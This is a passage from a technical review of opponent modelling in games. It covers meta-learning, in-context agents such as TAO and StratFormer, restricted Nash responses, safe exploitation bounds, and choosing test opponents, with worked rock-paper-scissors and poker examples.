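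In a wider comparison of 105 trained agents over 1,000 randomly drawn games, the meta-learners had the highest skill ratings for each type of robot and network. In *meta learning for wrestling*, a post on OpenAI's website, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues also released the simulated environments and trained agents.

### Generating opponents to train on

The wrestlers trained against opponents that the researchers had prepared. *L2E* ("learning to exploit"; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead generates training opponents as part of its method. It is designed for opponents that keep one unfamiliar strategy, so its inner and outer updates both use the same opponent.

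Its training opponents come from two procedures. One trains an opponent to beat the agent after the agent has adapted to it, which exposes weaknesses in how the agent adapts. The other trains opponents to win while behaving as differently as possible from those already in the pool. It measures the difference by comparing the sequences of situations and actions that two opponents produce.

In a match, the L2E agent takes three gradient steps, each based on 20 samples of play, for a total of about 60 hands of Leduc hold'em if one sample is one hand. After these steps, it averaged +1.34 against an opponent that always calls, +0.38 against one that bets according to the strength of its cards, and −0.03 against an equilibrium player. An agent that instead fitted an opponent model to its interactions and trained a best response to that model averaged −0.01, −0.13 and −0.36 against the same opponents.

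Wu and colleagues also trained an agent with the same two-level update against hand-specified or random opponents. It scored +1.27 against an opponent that moved at random, compared with +0.42 for L2E, but averaged −1.42 against the opponent that bet by its cards. Since the two agents adapt in much the same way, most of the difference in their results probably comes from the opponents they trained on. In a small soccer game, removing either of L2E's two procedures also lowered its score.

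A good score after three gradient steps might reflect a strong starting strategy and little adaptation. *L2E* partly addresses this by plotting the return after each step, and the return rose against all four opponents shown.

Wu and colleagues also ran a rock-paper-scissors experiment. L2E's starting strategy settled near, but not at, the equilibrium mix. After three steps against an opponent that always played rock, it played paper almost every time. A network that had learned to imitate the equilibrium mix adapted much more slowly. This does not mean the equilibrium mix is a bad starting point, because the imitating network had not been trained to adapt. As the two tiny agents above show, the speed of adaptation depends on the weights that produce the mix.

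### Reading the record of play

Changing weights during a match takes data and computation, and for these reasons *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a paper on language models, rejects repeated fine-tuning for real-time play. An in-context agent avoids the problem because it only has to read a longer input.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, built an early agent of this kind, Transformer Against Opponents (TAO). It learns from recorded games, in three stages:

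1. One network learns to turn an opponent's recorded play into a list of numbers that summarises its strategy. Training pushes it to produce summaries that help to predict the opponent's actions and that differ clearly between opponents.
2. A second network learns to choose actions. It sees fragments of an opponent's play, and training rewards it for copying what a near-best response to that opponent did.
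3. During a match, all weights stay frozen. TAO keeps the opponent's last five games in a window and reads fragments of them before choosing each action.

The second kind of training pushes a network towards Bayes' rule, because the network predicts most accurately when it gives each move the probability, given the record, that a best response would make it. Jing and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, TAO is equivalent to drawing one opponent at random from a Bayesian belief and playing the best response to it. Rosman and colleagues considered this as one way of exploring.

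However, copying best responses does not always earn the most. Suppose the record leaves a 40% chance that the rock-paper-scissors bot is paper-heavy and a 60% chance that it is scissors-heavy. A perfect imitator plays scissors 40% of the time and rock 60%, and earns 0.11 a round. Always playing scissors would earn 0.16. The imitator keeps trying both replies, which can be an advantage, but it doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors because every round reveals the opponent's move anyway.

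The experiments used a simple soccer game and a game in which two cooperating agents compete with one opponent to be near a target landmark, and the opponent is not told which landmark is the target. TAO trained on five opponents in each game, and the test added three unfamiliar ones. Opponents switched strategy without warning every 50 games, for 2,500 games. In soccer, TAO needed an average of 3.8 games to reach a target score against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 6.6 for the best earlier method. Jing and colleagues set the target score at the average of all the methods in the comparison, so the number of games needed depends on which methods were compared.

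They also tried windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 games. Against unfamiliar opponents, and against a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, windows longer than five games made TAO's results worse. They suggest that games from the previous opponent mislead it, as old rounds mislead an agent that counts moves. After a switch, a five-game window contains mostly new games after three games against the new opponent, but a twenty-game window takes eleven.

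TAO's window records the opponent's observations, actions and rewards. In poker, those observations would include the opponent's hidden cards, which a player could not know. Jing and colleagues also assume that the opponent keeps one strategy throughout each game and does not learn.

Two other papers from 2024 developed the idea. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* trained a single model to play any position in a game and exploit its opponent from the record of play. Jing, Liu and colleagues added search in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, so that the agent looks ahead before choosing a move, using a component that imitates the opponent.

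### StratFormer

StratFormer, the poker agent of Caen et al., takes as input a record of play in Leduc hold'em, with an entry for every decision by either player. Each entry uses only information the agent could see. It describes the cards, the pot and the betting, and includes running totals of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five contexts, such as in the first betting round or when facing a raise. The network can process about 375 hands at once.

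Before any opponent modelling, the network learned to copy a precomputed equilibrium strategy until it matched it on 96% of actions. Training then had two phases.

In the modelling phase, the agent played the equilibrium strategy while part of the network learned to predict the opponent's next action. The agent made a random legal move 15% of the time to also see how opponents respond to unusual play. The phase ended when the predictions were accurate enough.

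In the exploitation phase, the agent played its own strategy and learned from two teachers at once:

loss = λ × penalty for differing from equilibrium play + (1 − λ) × penalty for differing from the best response

A λ of 1 would mean pure imitation of the equilibrium, and a λ of 0 pure imitation of the best response. Its value depended on how exploitable the training opponent was:

λ = 0.35 × (1 − exploitability / 0.40), with a minimum of 0

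λ was 0.35 against an equilibrium player, 0.22 against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.15 big blinds a hand, and 0 against opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 or more. The network also kept learning to predict the opponent, but this objective had a smaller weight than before. At test time StratFormer uses neither λ nor the two teachers, so it has to infer from the record how far to depart from equilibrium play.

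Caen et al. trained StratFormer on 50 opponents and tested it on 12 others. They made each opponent by shifting the equilibrium strategy in a particular direction, such as towards more calling, wherever it mixes actions. The test opponents were mild and strong versions of six styles. StratFormer and an equilibrium player faced each test opponent with identical cards. The table gives StratFormer's gain over the equilibrium player and each opponent's exploitability, both in big blinds per hand.

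| Opponent's style | Mild version: exploitability | Mild version: gain | Strong version: exploitability | Strong version: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely raises | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Calls too often | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Plays many hands and raises often | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Plays few hands and rarely raises | 0.33 | +0.071 | 0.53 | +0.046 |
| Folds too often | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | +0.084 |
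| Raises almost constantly | 0.46 | +0.173 | 1.26 | +0.821 |

StratFormer's average gain was +0.106, but most of it came from the strong version of the constant raiser, and without that opponent the average is +0.041. By the paper's count, six of the twelve gains were statistically significant. Even against the constant raiser, StratFormer gained only about two thirds of the amount that opponent's exploitability allowed, and against the strong version of the frequent caller it gained about 2%.

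The most informative failure is the loss of 0.171 to the mild version of the frequent caller. Caen et al. suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against an opponent that seldom folds. An agent that had recognised this opponent and learned the right reply would have bluffed less, so the problem may lie in the reply. Caen et al. conclude that accurate modelling is not enough.

Against equilibrium play, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium player did. Caen et al. treat this as evidence that the agent remains fairly safe, but it is weak evidence. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even against an equilibrium player, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. They do not report how much a well-informed opponent could win from StratFormer. They also argue that imitating best responses protects equilibrium play, because the best response to an equilibrium strategy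 is that strategy itself. But in rock-paper-scissors, every move is a best response to the equilibrium player, so a learner that copied one of them could end up always playing rock.

Variants of the agent show which design choices mattered. With λ fixed at 0 and no separate phases, the average gain was +0.102, almost the same as for the full agent, but the result against equilibrium play was −0.101. With λ fixed at 0.5, the agent lost 0.042 on average. Recording only the agent's own decisions halved the average gain to +0.051. Caen et al. tested each variant in a single run of 1,500 hands and the full agent in three runs of 3,000, so small differences between them mean little.

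The paper does not break down StratFormer's gain by hand number, so its results cannot show whether the agent reached its profitable play after 20 hands or 2,000, or how much of that play was there from the first hand. Caen et al. leave opponents that switch strategy mid-match to future work, and StratFormer's design suggests it would struggle against them. It trained against a single opponent for each stretch of 250 hands, so training did not teach the network to expect an opponent to change. The running totals also count every hand since the start, so they would lag after a switch, as the counts in fictitious play do.

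### AlphaExploitem

*AlphaExploitem* describes a poker agent that also reads earlier hands but learns from reward, without a teacher that has access to the best response. The lower level of its network summarises each completed hand, and the upper level turns these summaries into a description of the session so far. Separate parts of the network handle the cards and betting of the current hand.

The agent trained against three groups of opponents. The first was a league of its own strongest past versions, which taught it sound play. The second was a set of deliberately flawed bots, such as one that raises almost every time. The third was a store of older copies of itself, including weaker ones, which exposed it to flaws that nobody had designed.

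The researchers measured what the record of earlier hands contributes by testing the same trained agent with those hands hidden. The agent played against both bots from training and held-out bots. The rewards below are in big blinds per hand.

| Game and opponents | With the record | With the record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar bots | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| Leduc, held-out bots | +1.16 | +0.52 |
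| Kuhn, familiar bots | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn, held-out bots | +0.10 | +0.03 |

In Leduc, the agent kept about half of its reward when the record was hidden, so that half cannot come from adapting to the opponent. It reflects a fixed style that does well against weak players in general. Measuring only the full reward would have made all of it look like the result of adaptation. The paper calls the other half a lower bound on the value of the record, because even without the record the agent won more than an equilibrium player would. That half could also be an overestimate, since a network that has learned to rely on the record may play worse without it than one that never had it. However, an agent trained only in the league, with no access to earlier hands, earned about +0.5 against the familiar Leduc bots, close to the figure with the record hidden, which is evidence against an overestimate.

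The agent gained as much against held-out Leduc bots as against familiar ones. Many of the held-out bots are variations on the training styles, such as a slightly less aggressive version of the bot that always raises, so the result shows adaptation to new versions of known weaknesses more than to new kinds of weakness. Against a computed equilibrium player in Leduc, the agent nearly broke even.

One held-out Kuhn bot alternates every 50 hands between always raising and always folding, although the paper states that its test bots never change strategy. The paper also states that it has no measure for opponents that change strategy, and it does not analyze how the agent's play changed after this bot's switches. The agent can read only a limited number of earlier hands, so it would lose the oldest ones in a long session.

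### When modelling the opponent helps

An agent with an opponent model may beat one without it for reasons unrelated to adapting during play. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) separated two of these reasons in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* In their test game, two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only the nearby squares. One learning agent uses a standard reinforcement-learning method. The other is the same, except that a transformer uses the opponent's visible movements to give the agent a map of where the opponent is probably heading. Both agents trained against an opponent that goes for the nearest food.

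On a map with scattered food, an even share is 3.5 pieces a game. Where both agents had trained well, the predictions added 0.41 to 0.64 pieces against the training opponent. They added 0.31 to 0.52 against a forager that the agent had never met, though the transformer had seen that forager's style in earlier training. Against a tracker, which saw the whole map and raced for the food nearest the agent, they added at most 0.12.

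Petran and Edelkamp attribute the difference to how much new information the prediction gives the agent. The agent doesn't already know where a forager is heading, but the tracker's plans depend on the agent's own position, which it does know. Predictions also helped little on a map with food packed together, since a player who loses one piece soon finds another.

Under a less stable training method, the ordinary agent often learned badly while the agent with predictions always learned something useful, and the gap reached 1.5 pieces. The researchers then blanked out the prediction map during the test. Where both agents had trained well, this erased the advantage in five of six comparisons, so the agent had been using the predictions as it played. Where training was unstable, an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 pieces remained, so the model had mainly helped the agent to train.

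The blanking test is imperfect because the agent never trained with an empty map, so its score may fall partly because the input is unfamiliar. Each setting also had only three training runs. The test would still be useful for any agent with a separate opponent model, because it requires only another round of evaluation.

### What each method needs during a match

The agents in this table differ in what they must be able to see and do once a match has started.

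| Agent | Weight changes during a match | What it uses during a match | What training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shedivat and colleagues | Three gradient steps per update | Its own recent play and rewards, up to 75 bouts | Opponents saved at many stages of their training |
| L2E | Three gradient steps | Its own play and rewards, 20 samples for each step | No prepared opponents |
| TAO | None | What the opponent saw, did and earned in its last five games | Recorded games, mostly by near-best responses |
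| StratFormer | None | Both players' actions, running totals and any cards shown | The exact equilibrium and the exact best response to each training opponent |
| AlphaExploitem | None | Actions and cards shown in earlier hands | A league, flawed bots and old copies of itself |

None of these methods needs to know the equilibrium during a match. StratFormer needs it in training, along with exact best responses, and researchers would have to approximate both for a game as large as Texas hold'em. AlphaExploitem needs neither, but someone has to design its flawed bots, and the paper notes that this may be harder in a larger game.

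Agents that take gradient steps depend on their own rewards, so they learn slowly from rounds whose outcome is mostly luck. StratFormer and AlphaExploitem can learn from the opponent's actions even in a hand where they won almost nothing. But their weights cannot change, so how well they handle a strategy unlike anything in training depends on how well the frozen network generalises. An agent that keeps training during a match can eventually learn a reply to such a strategy, as the wrestler that kept training did when it had more than 50 bouts per block.

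Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. In the wrestling experiments, which used small networks from 2017, the recurrent agent that carried its memory between bouts usually did no better than one that did not, and the meta-learners outranked both. The TAO, StratFormer and AlphaExploitem experiments did not include an agent that takes gradient steps during the match, so they cannot show whether reading the record of play has since become the faster way to adapt.

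## Deciding how far to depart from equilibrium play

Exploiting an opponent makes an agent exploitable itself, so the agent has to decide how much to rely on what it has learned. An agent that adapts quickly acts on little evidence, when its opponent model is most likely to be wrong.

### The break-even point

Suppose the agent plays rock with weight w and otherwise picks a move uniformly at random. Against the scissors-heavy bot (20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors), it gains 0.4w a round, because the random part earns nothing. An opponent who knows the agent's strategy plays paper every time and wins w a round. If the model is right with probability q, and the agent otherwise faces this perfect counter, it earns on average

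0.4w × q − w × (1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 1/1.4, or about 71%. The weight cancels out, so it affects how much the agent can win or lose but not whether the bet is worth making.

The threshold depends on which opponent the agent faces if its model is wrong. If the alternative is the paper-heavy bot, rock loses only 0.4 a round and the threshold falls to 50%. An agent that starts with even odds between the two bots is 75% sure of the scissors-heavy one after seeing scissors once, which seems to be enough by either standard. But the agent considers only those two strategies, so it gives no probability to an opponent who is luring it into playing rock.

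The agent can also get better terms by mixing rock with something other than uniform play.

| The agent plays | Gain against the bot | Loss to a perfect counter | Model must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rock with weight 1/3, otherwise uniform | 0.13 | 0.33 | 71% of the time |
| Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 56% of the time |
| Always rock | 0.40 | 1.00 | 71% of the time |

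The mixture of rock and scissors earns twice as much as the second row for the same risk. Scissors earn nothing against the bot but beat the paper that a punisher would play. The mixture also leaves out paper, which loses to the bot.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, gave a general method for finding such mixtures. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game, and its own strategy in that equilibrium is called the restricted Nash response. This is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

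In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's strategy changes abruptly at two values of p. Below 56%, the free part of the opponent's play can add enough rock and paper to offset the bot's excess of scissors, so the agent plays uniformly. Between 56% and 83%, it plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Above 83%, it always plays rock. Larger games have many more steps between the two extremes, and varying p traces a curve of gain against exploitability.

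Johanson and colleagues proved that every point on this curve is efficient, meaning that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. The proof rests on the agent's payoff in the modified game:

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (value of the game − exploitability)

Any strategy that is no more exploitable than the computed response does at least as well on the second term. If it also earned more against the model, it would be better in the modified game, so the computed response would not have been an equilibrium strategy.

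*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed choosing the most profitable strategy whose worst-case loss stays within a bound ε. Computing this strategy directly was practical only for rock-paper-scissors. A restricted Nash response needs only an equilibrium solver, and Johanson and colleagues computed each of theirs in less than a day for a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em.

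They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted response to each model. They chose p so that the restricted responses were exploitable for about 100 millibets a hand (a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand). Against A60, the weakest program, an approximate equilibrium strategy won 93 millibets a hand, the restricted response 582 and the best response 2,170. But the best response to A60 lost between 305 and 701 to every other program, while the restricted response never lost more than 45. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

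Small errors in the opponent model also mattered. Two of the programs differed only in how long their equilibrium computation had run, but a best response to one earned 30% less against the other than a best response computed for that opponent. The same mismatch reduced the restricted responses' winnings by 6 millibets out of 111.

Johanson and colleagues then built adaptive players that chose among four prepared responses according to how well each did during a 1,000-hand match. They tested these players against two competition programs that they had not modelled. The player with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy, and the one with best responses did poorly. Restricted responses helped because an unfamiliar opponent rarely matches any prepared model exactly. The players adapted quickly, but preparing their responses had taken millions of hands.

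In very large games, an agent can search only a few moves ahead and must estimate the value of later positions. If those estimates assume sound play, the agent cannot account for mistakes that the opponent will make beyond the search limit. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) demonstrates this on a 2-by-2 version of Battleships, with an opponent who never shoots at the top left corner. A restricted response that searched to depth 2 and used optimal-play values beyond that gained nothing. The paper's method, which also adapts to the opponent beyond the limit, matched a restricted response computed on the whole game.

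### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some expected loss to a perfect counter. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked when an agent can exploit an opponent and still guarantee at least the value of the game over the match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) restates their answer that, in a two-player zero-sum game, safe exploitation is possible when the opponent's strategy fails to be a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Such a strategy is called a gift because the agent can earn more than the value of the game against it without risk.

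The agent keeps a running total, k, of its expected gains, starting from 0. In each round it may play any strategy with an exploitability of at most k. It then adds to k the expected payoff of its strategy against the opponent's actual move, minus the value of the game. If the agent took a risk and the opponent took advantage of it, k falls.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every opponent strategy earns 0 against uniform play, the only equilibrium strategy, and is therefore a best response to it. Even against the scissors-heavy bot, k stays at 0 and the agent must play uniformly for the whole match.

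Adding a bad move changes this. Suppose players may also pass, which loses to rock, paper and scissors and ties with another pass. Passing is never better than playing rock, so it is dominated and the equilibrium strategy never uses it. If the bot passes in 5% of rounds and otherwise plays as before, the equilibrium player wins a point from each pass. After the first pass, which takes 20 rounds on average, k is 1 and the agent may always play rock, which now earns 0.43 a round. If the bot plays paper in the next round, k returns to 0 and the agent has to wait for another pass. After about 30 rounds on average, the agent can play rock in every remaining round.

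Relaxing this strict guarantee slightly can greatly increase the agent's winnings. Suppose the agent may risk 3 points over a 1,000-round match of plain rock-paper-scissors. It plays rock every round, but if it falls 3 points behind, it switches to uniform random play for the rest of the match. Against the scissors-heavy bot, it reaches that limit in one match out of 27 and averages about 385 points, compared with 400 for always playing rock. McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection algorithm is similar and adds a small allowance to the permitted risk each round, though they proved it safe only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Wang et al. (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, instead accepted a guarantee that holds with high probability, and tested their method on repeated rock-paper-scissors and a table-tennis robot.

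None of these match-long guarantees makes an agent notice a switch quickly. If the agent with the 3-point limit is about 200 points ahead when the bot becomes paper-heavy after round 500, it can lose all 200 by continuing to play rock. It would still count as safe because it would finish no more than 3 points down.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that exploiting an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than it already was.

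### Checking a strategy before playing it

Restricted Nash response leaves open which p to use when the model comes from a few hundred hands. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, choose it during the match. Their agent starts with equilibrium play in Leduc hold'em and reviews its strategy at six checkpoints over 800 hands:

1. It puts a confidence interval around the frequency of each of the opponent's actions in each type of situation. It counts a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
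2. It builds a model that assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows.
3. It computes restricted responses for several values of p.
4. For each response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. It plays the response only if the answer is at most 0.15 chips a hand.

The last step does not use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's gain but cannot raise its exploitability above the limit. But the limit applies to each hand, so a perfect opponent could win up to 120 chips over the match.

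Against 24 opponents, the agent gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match. Another agent with the same model, which played a full best response with probability one half and the equilibrium otherwise, gained 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the limit. This second agent corresponds to the second row of the table above, where the agent mixes always-rock with uniform play.

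Li and Huang's agent captured less than a fifth of the 1.169 chips that best responses to the opponents' true strategies would have earned, partly because it needs so much evidence. They estimate that confirming a change in one frequency from 10% to 28% takes around 1,000 observations of the situation, and 800 hands provide only tens. With a slightly more sensitive detector, the agent departed from equilibrium against 1 of 12 opponents with small, widespread flaws in 800 hands, 5 in 2,400 and 7 in 5,000. Its detector allows at most a 5% chance of any false alarm during a match, a much stricter standard than the break-even points above. A looser standard could make the agent adapt faster, and the exploitability check would still cap the loss.

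In poker, the agent may also have to risk losses to learn how its opponent plays, because a fold hides the opponent's cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) studies an agent that deliberately carries some hands to a showdown to see those cards. It chooses only among strategies whose worst-case loss stays within a limit. The number of hands it needs is inversely proportional to how often such a strategy can reach the situation in question, and halving the error takes four times as many hands. In one test against an opponent who folded too often, a million hands of this probing raised the gain the agent could guarantee by about 40%.

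An agent that uses up its permitted deviation early may be unable to exploit a bigger weakness that the opponent reveals later. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) fixes the total amount its agent can deviate in a session and learns to estimate how valuable the remaining amount will be later. If the opponent's recent actions differ too much from its earlier ones, the agent returns to its starting strategy. In Leduc hold'em, it captured 78% of valuable late opportunities, compared with 63% for a version that considered only the current decision. It gained 0.072 over the starting strategy against weak opponents and did 0.013 worse against the opponent that hurt it most.

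Their allowance is measured in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. KL divergence does not track exploitability closely. In the table above, the second and third strategies are equally exploitable, but their divergences from uniform play are 0.10 and 0.46. An agent with a KL allowance therefore still needs a separate test of how much a punisher could win from it.

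### Adapting to one opponent while another learns to punish

Li and Huang could calculate exploitability exactly because Leduc hold'em is small. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, instead trained an opponent to exploit the agent. In their two games, the agent and its opponent control different joints of the same simulated robot, a swimmer in one game and a four-legged "ant" in the other. The agent earns points for moving the robot forward and the opponent for moving it backward.

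Before the test, Shen and How trained five policies for each side, along with a separate opponent, the first exploiter, trained only to beat the agent's five. The agent did not learn from games against this exploiter before the test. In the test, they froze the first exploiter and gave the agent ten episodes against it to learn from. Meanwhile, a second exploiter started as a copy of the first and kept training against the agent as the agent changed. The agent's results against the first exploiter measured adaptation, and those against the second measured robustness.

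The agent adapts by training against an estimated opponent. Shen and How fit this estimate to three objectives: imitating the moves seen in the ten episodes, staying close to the five opponents from the first stage, and continuing to learn to beat the agent. The table shows the results of removing each objective. They scaled the scores so that an agent trained directly against the first exploiter gets 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, and an agent trained only against the five earlier opponents gets 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

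| Version | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three objectives | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without staying close to the five | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without imitating the observed moves | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without learning to beat the agent | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The version in the second row adapted best in both games but was by far the easiest to exploit. A test against only the first exploiter would have ranked it best.

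Shen and How chose the objective weights using results against both exploiters, so the full method's scores are probably somewhat inflated. The method uses few episodes but a lot of computation, with training curves that run for tens of millions of simulated steps. A trained exploiter can also miss weaknesses that a perfect one would find, so a good robustness score shows only that this exploiter did poorly against the agent.

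### Scoring adaptation and punishment together

A score for adaptation therefore needs to be reported with a score against an opponent built to exploit the agent. *AlphaExploitem* and Caen et al., whose StratFormer training pulled the agent towards equilibrium play against less exploitable opponents, both checked their agents' soundness against an equilibrium player. That test is not enough, because an equilibrium player does not change its play to attack a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock breaks even against it. A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), opponents automatically optimised for profit alone in four economic games exploited agents that were otherwise strong.

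The opponent that punishes the agent also has to act while the agent is adapting, because the agent's exploitability changes whenever its strategy does. Li and Huang ran two tests of this kind. In the first, the opponent recomputed a perfect counter each time the agent changed its strategy. Their agent never lost more than 0.063 chips on average in any hand, while the same system without the exploitability limit lost 1.79 a hand. In the second, the opponent played with an obvious flaw until the agent started to exploit it, then switched to a perfect counter. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

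Davis (2015) points out that exploitability does not account for how unlikely the worst case may be. It can also correlate poorly with results against actual opponents. The weight given to the punisher should therefore depend on how often the agent will meet one. If 10% of opponents are perfect punishers and the rest are scissors-heavy bots, always-rock earns the most, at 0.26 a round. At 30%, the mixture of rock and scissors is best, earning 0.09, while always-rock loses 0.02. At 50%, uniform play is best and earns 0. Shen and How add their two scaled scores into an overall score, which builds one such weighting into the ranking. Reporting the two scores separately lets readers apply their own weighting.

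## Choosing the opponents for a test

An agent's adaptation and safety results both depend on which opponents it plays. Always playing rock earns about 400 points in a 1,000-round match against the scissors-heavy bot, but loses every round to a bot that always plays paper. A tester has to decide which opponents to include, how many to use, which to keep out of the agent's training, when they switch strategy, and how much weight to give each one.

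### A field of 43 bots

Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 bots from Billings's competitions. Entrants wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are simpler seed programs. Some bots ignore the other player, such as R226BOT and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others, like COPYBOT, react only to the last round. The strongest search the whole match for patterns. All 43 are free to download in OpenSpiel, a library of games for research.

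An agent's score combines its average result with its worst one:

score = average return across the bots − largest average loss to any single bot

R226BOT scores about −612. Its largest loss is 399.8 points, almost exactly what an opponent would win by always playing rock. The top scorer is Greenberg, with 288.15 − 3.65 = 284.50. It won the second competition by adding more advanced pattern matching to Iocaine Powder's design.

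The second term matters because an agent can have a good average and still lose badly to one opponent. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote rock-paper-scissors programs, each meant to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. When the model read descriptions of those earlier programs, its programs averaged 130.2 points against the 43 bots, with a largest loss of 66.7. When it had no information about opponents, they averaged 135.3, but the largest loss was 614.2.

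| Agent | Average return | Largest loss | Score | Trained against the 43 bots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 | No, written by hand |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 | No, written by hand |
| PopRL, the best trained agent | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 | Yes, all of them |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 | No |
| Best agent trained only against itself | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 | No |
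| Gemma 3 27B, a language model | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 | No |
| Programs by Hennes and colleagues, best variant | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 | No |

PopRL is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning against the 43 bots and a copy of itself. It scored 247.02 against bots it had already played in training, while the agents in the last four rows first played them in the test, so comparing the scores directly favours PopRL.

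The later results from Hennes and colleagues did not beat PopRL or Greenberg. The score for their best variant is an average over five runs. The highest score of any single run was 155.9, but it came from a variant that averaged only 55.8, so reporting only the best run would give a very different impression. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, generated their programs, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models could write.

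The largest loss to any bot only approximates exploitability, because a better-informed opponent might win more. Lanctot and colleagues tested this approximation by training eight exploiters against each bot, one for each combination of two learning methods and four memory lengths, and keeping the best result. On average, the best exploiter won 420.3 points a match and the most damaging of the 43 bots won 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most bots, this ratio was between 50% and 100%.

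Testing an agent against existing bots, instead of training exploiters against it, saves millions of training matches, but it works only if some of those bots can exploit the agent's particular mistakes. It is least trustworthy for an agent that trained against the same bots, as PopRL did, because the agent has already learned to avoid their attacks. A tester could use the bots for a first ranking, then train new exploiters against the top few agents.

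### How many opponents and how many matches

Results vary widely from bot to bot. Chinchilla lost on average to 15 of the 43 bots but won more than 840 points a match from each of six others. Its overall average was 201 points, and a test against ten randomly chosen bots would typically have missed that figure by about 90. Lanctot and colleagues tested agents on ten bots at a time but repeated the experiment with 50 different sets of ten, which removes most of this error.

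The largest-loss term has the opposite problem because it grows as a tester adds opponents. Uniform random play cannot lose on average, so the largest loss of 9.31 points that Lanctot and colleagues measured for it is due to luck. The score of a 1,000-round match against a random player has a standard deviation of about 26 points. Averaging 50 matches per bot reduces this to about 3.7 points, but the worst of 43 such averages will typically be about 8 points below zero. With ten matches per bot, as Lanctot and colleagues ran for their language models, an unexploitable agent would appear to lose about 18 points to its worst opponent. With 1,000 matches per bot, that apparent loss falls below 2 points.

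Differences of a few points in the table's third column are therefore mostly meaningless unless every agent played many matches. Doubling the number of opponents without adding matches makes every agent look slightly more exploitable. One remedy is to find the most damaging bot in one set of matches and measure the loss to it in a second set.

### What "unseen" can mean

A paper may call its test opponents unseen when only a little about them is new.

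| What is new | Example in rock-paper-scissors | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Training included scissors-heavy bots, and the test bot plays 22% rock, 19% paper, 59% scissors | Recognise a familiar strategy despite small differences |
| The member of a known family | Training included rock-heavy and scissors-heavy bots, and the test bot is paper-heavy | Apply a known pattern, that one move comes up too often, to a new case |
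| The kind of strategy | Training included only bots with fixed proportions, and the test bot is COPYBOT | Discover that the opponent's moves depend on its own |

The test opponents that Caen et al. used for StratFormer are new mainly in the first sense. One generator produced both the training and the test opponents by shifting equilibrium play and adding random noise. The training opponents had shifts of every strength from 0 to 1, while the test opponents had strengths of 0.35 and 0.70 and new random seeds. The generator changes only mixed choices, so if equilibrium play always raises with a certain hand, every generated opponent does too. A human beginner who sometimes folds that hand would be a new kind of opponent, which the test doesn't include.

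Lanctot and colleagues measured how much performance drops when opponents are more novel. They trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 of the bots, tested it on the other 13, and repeated this with ten different splits. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| The bot whose moves the network predicts | Its opponent is a training bot | Its opponent is a held-out bot |
|---|---|---|
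| Training bot | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| Held-out bot | 57.8% | 55.7% |

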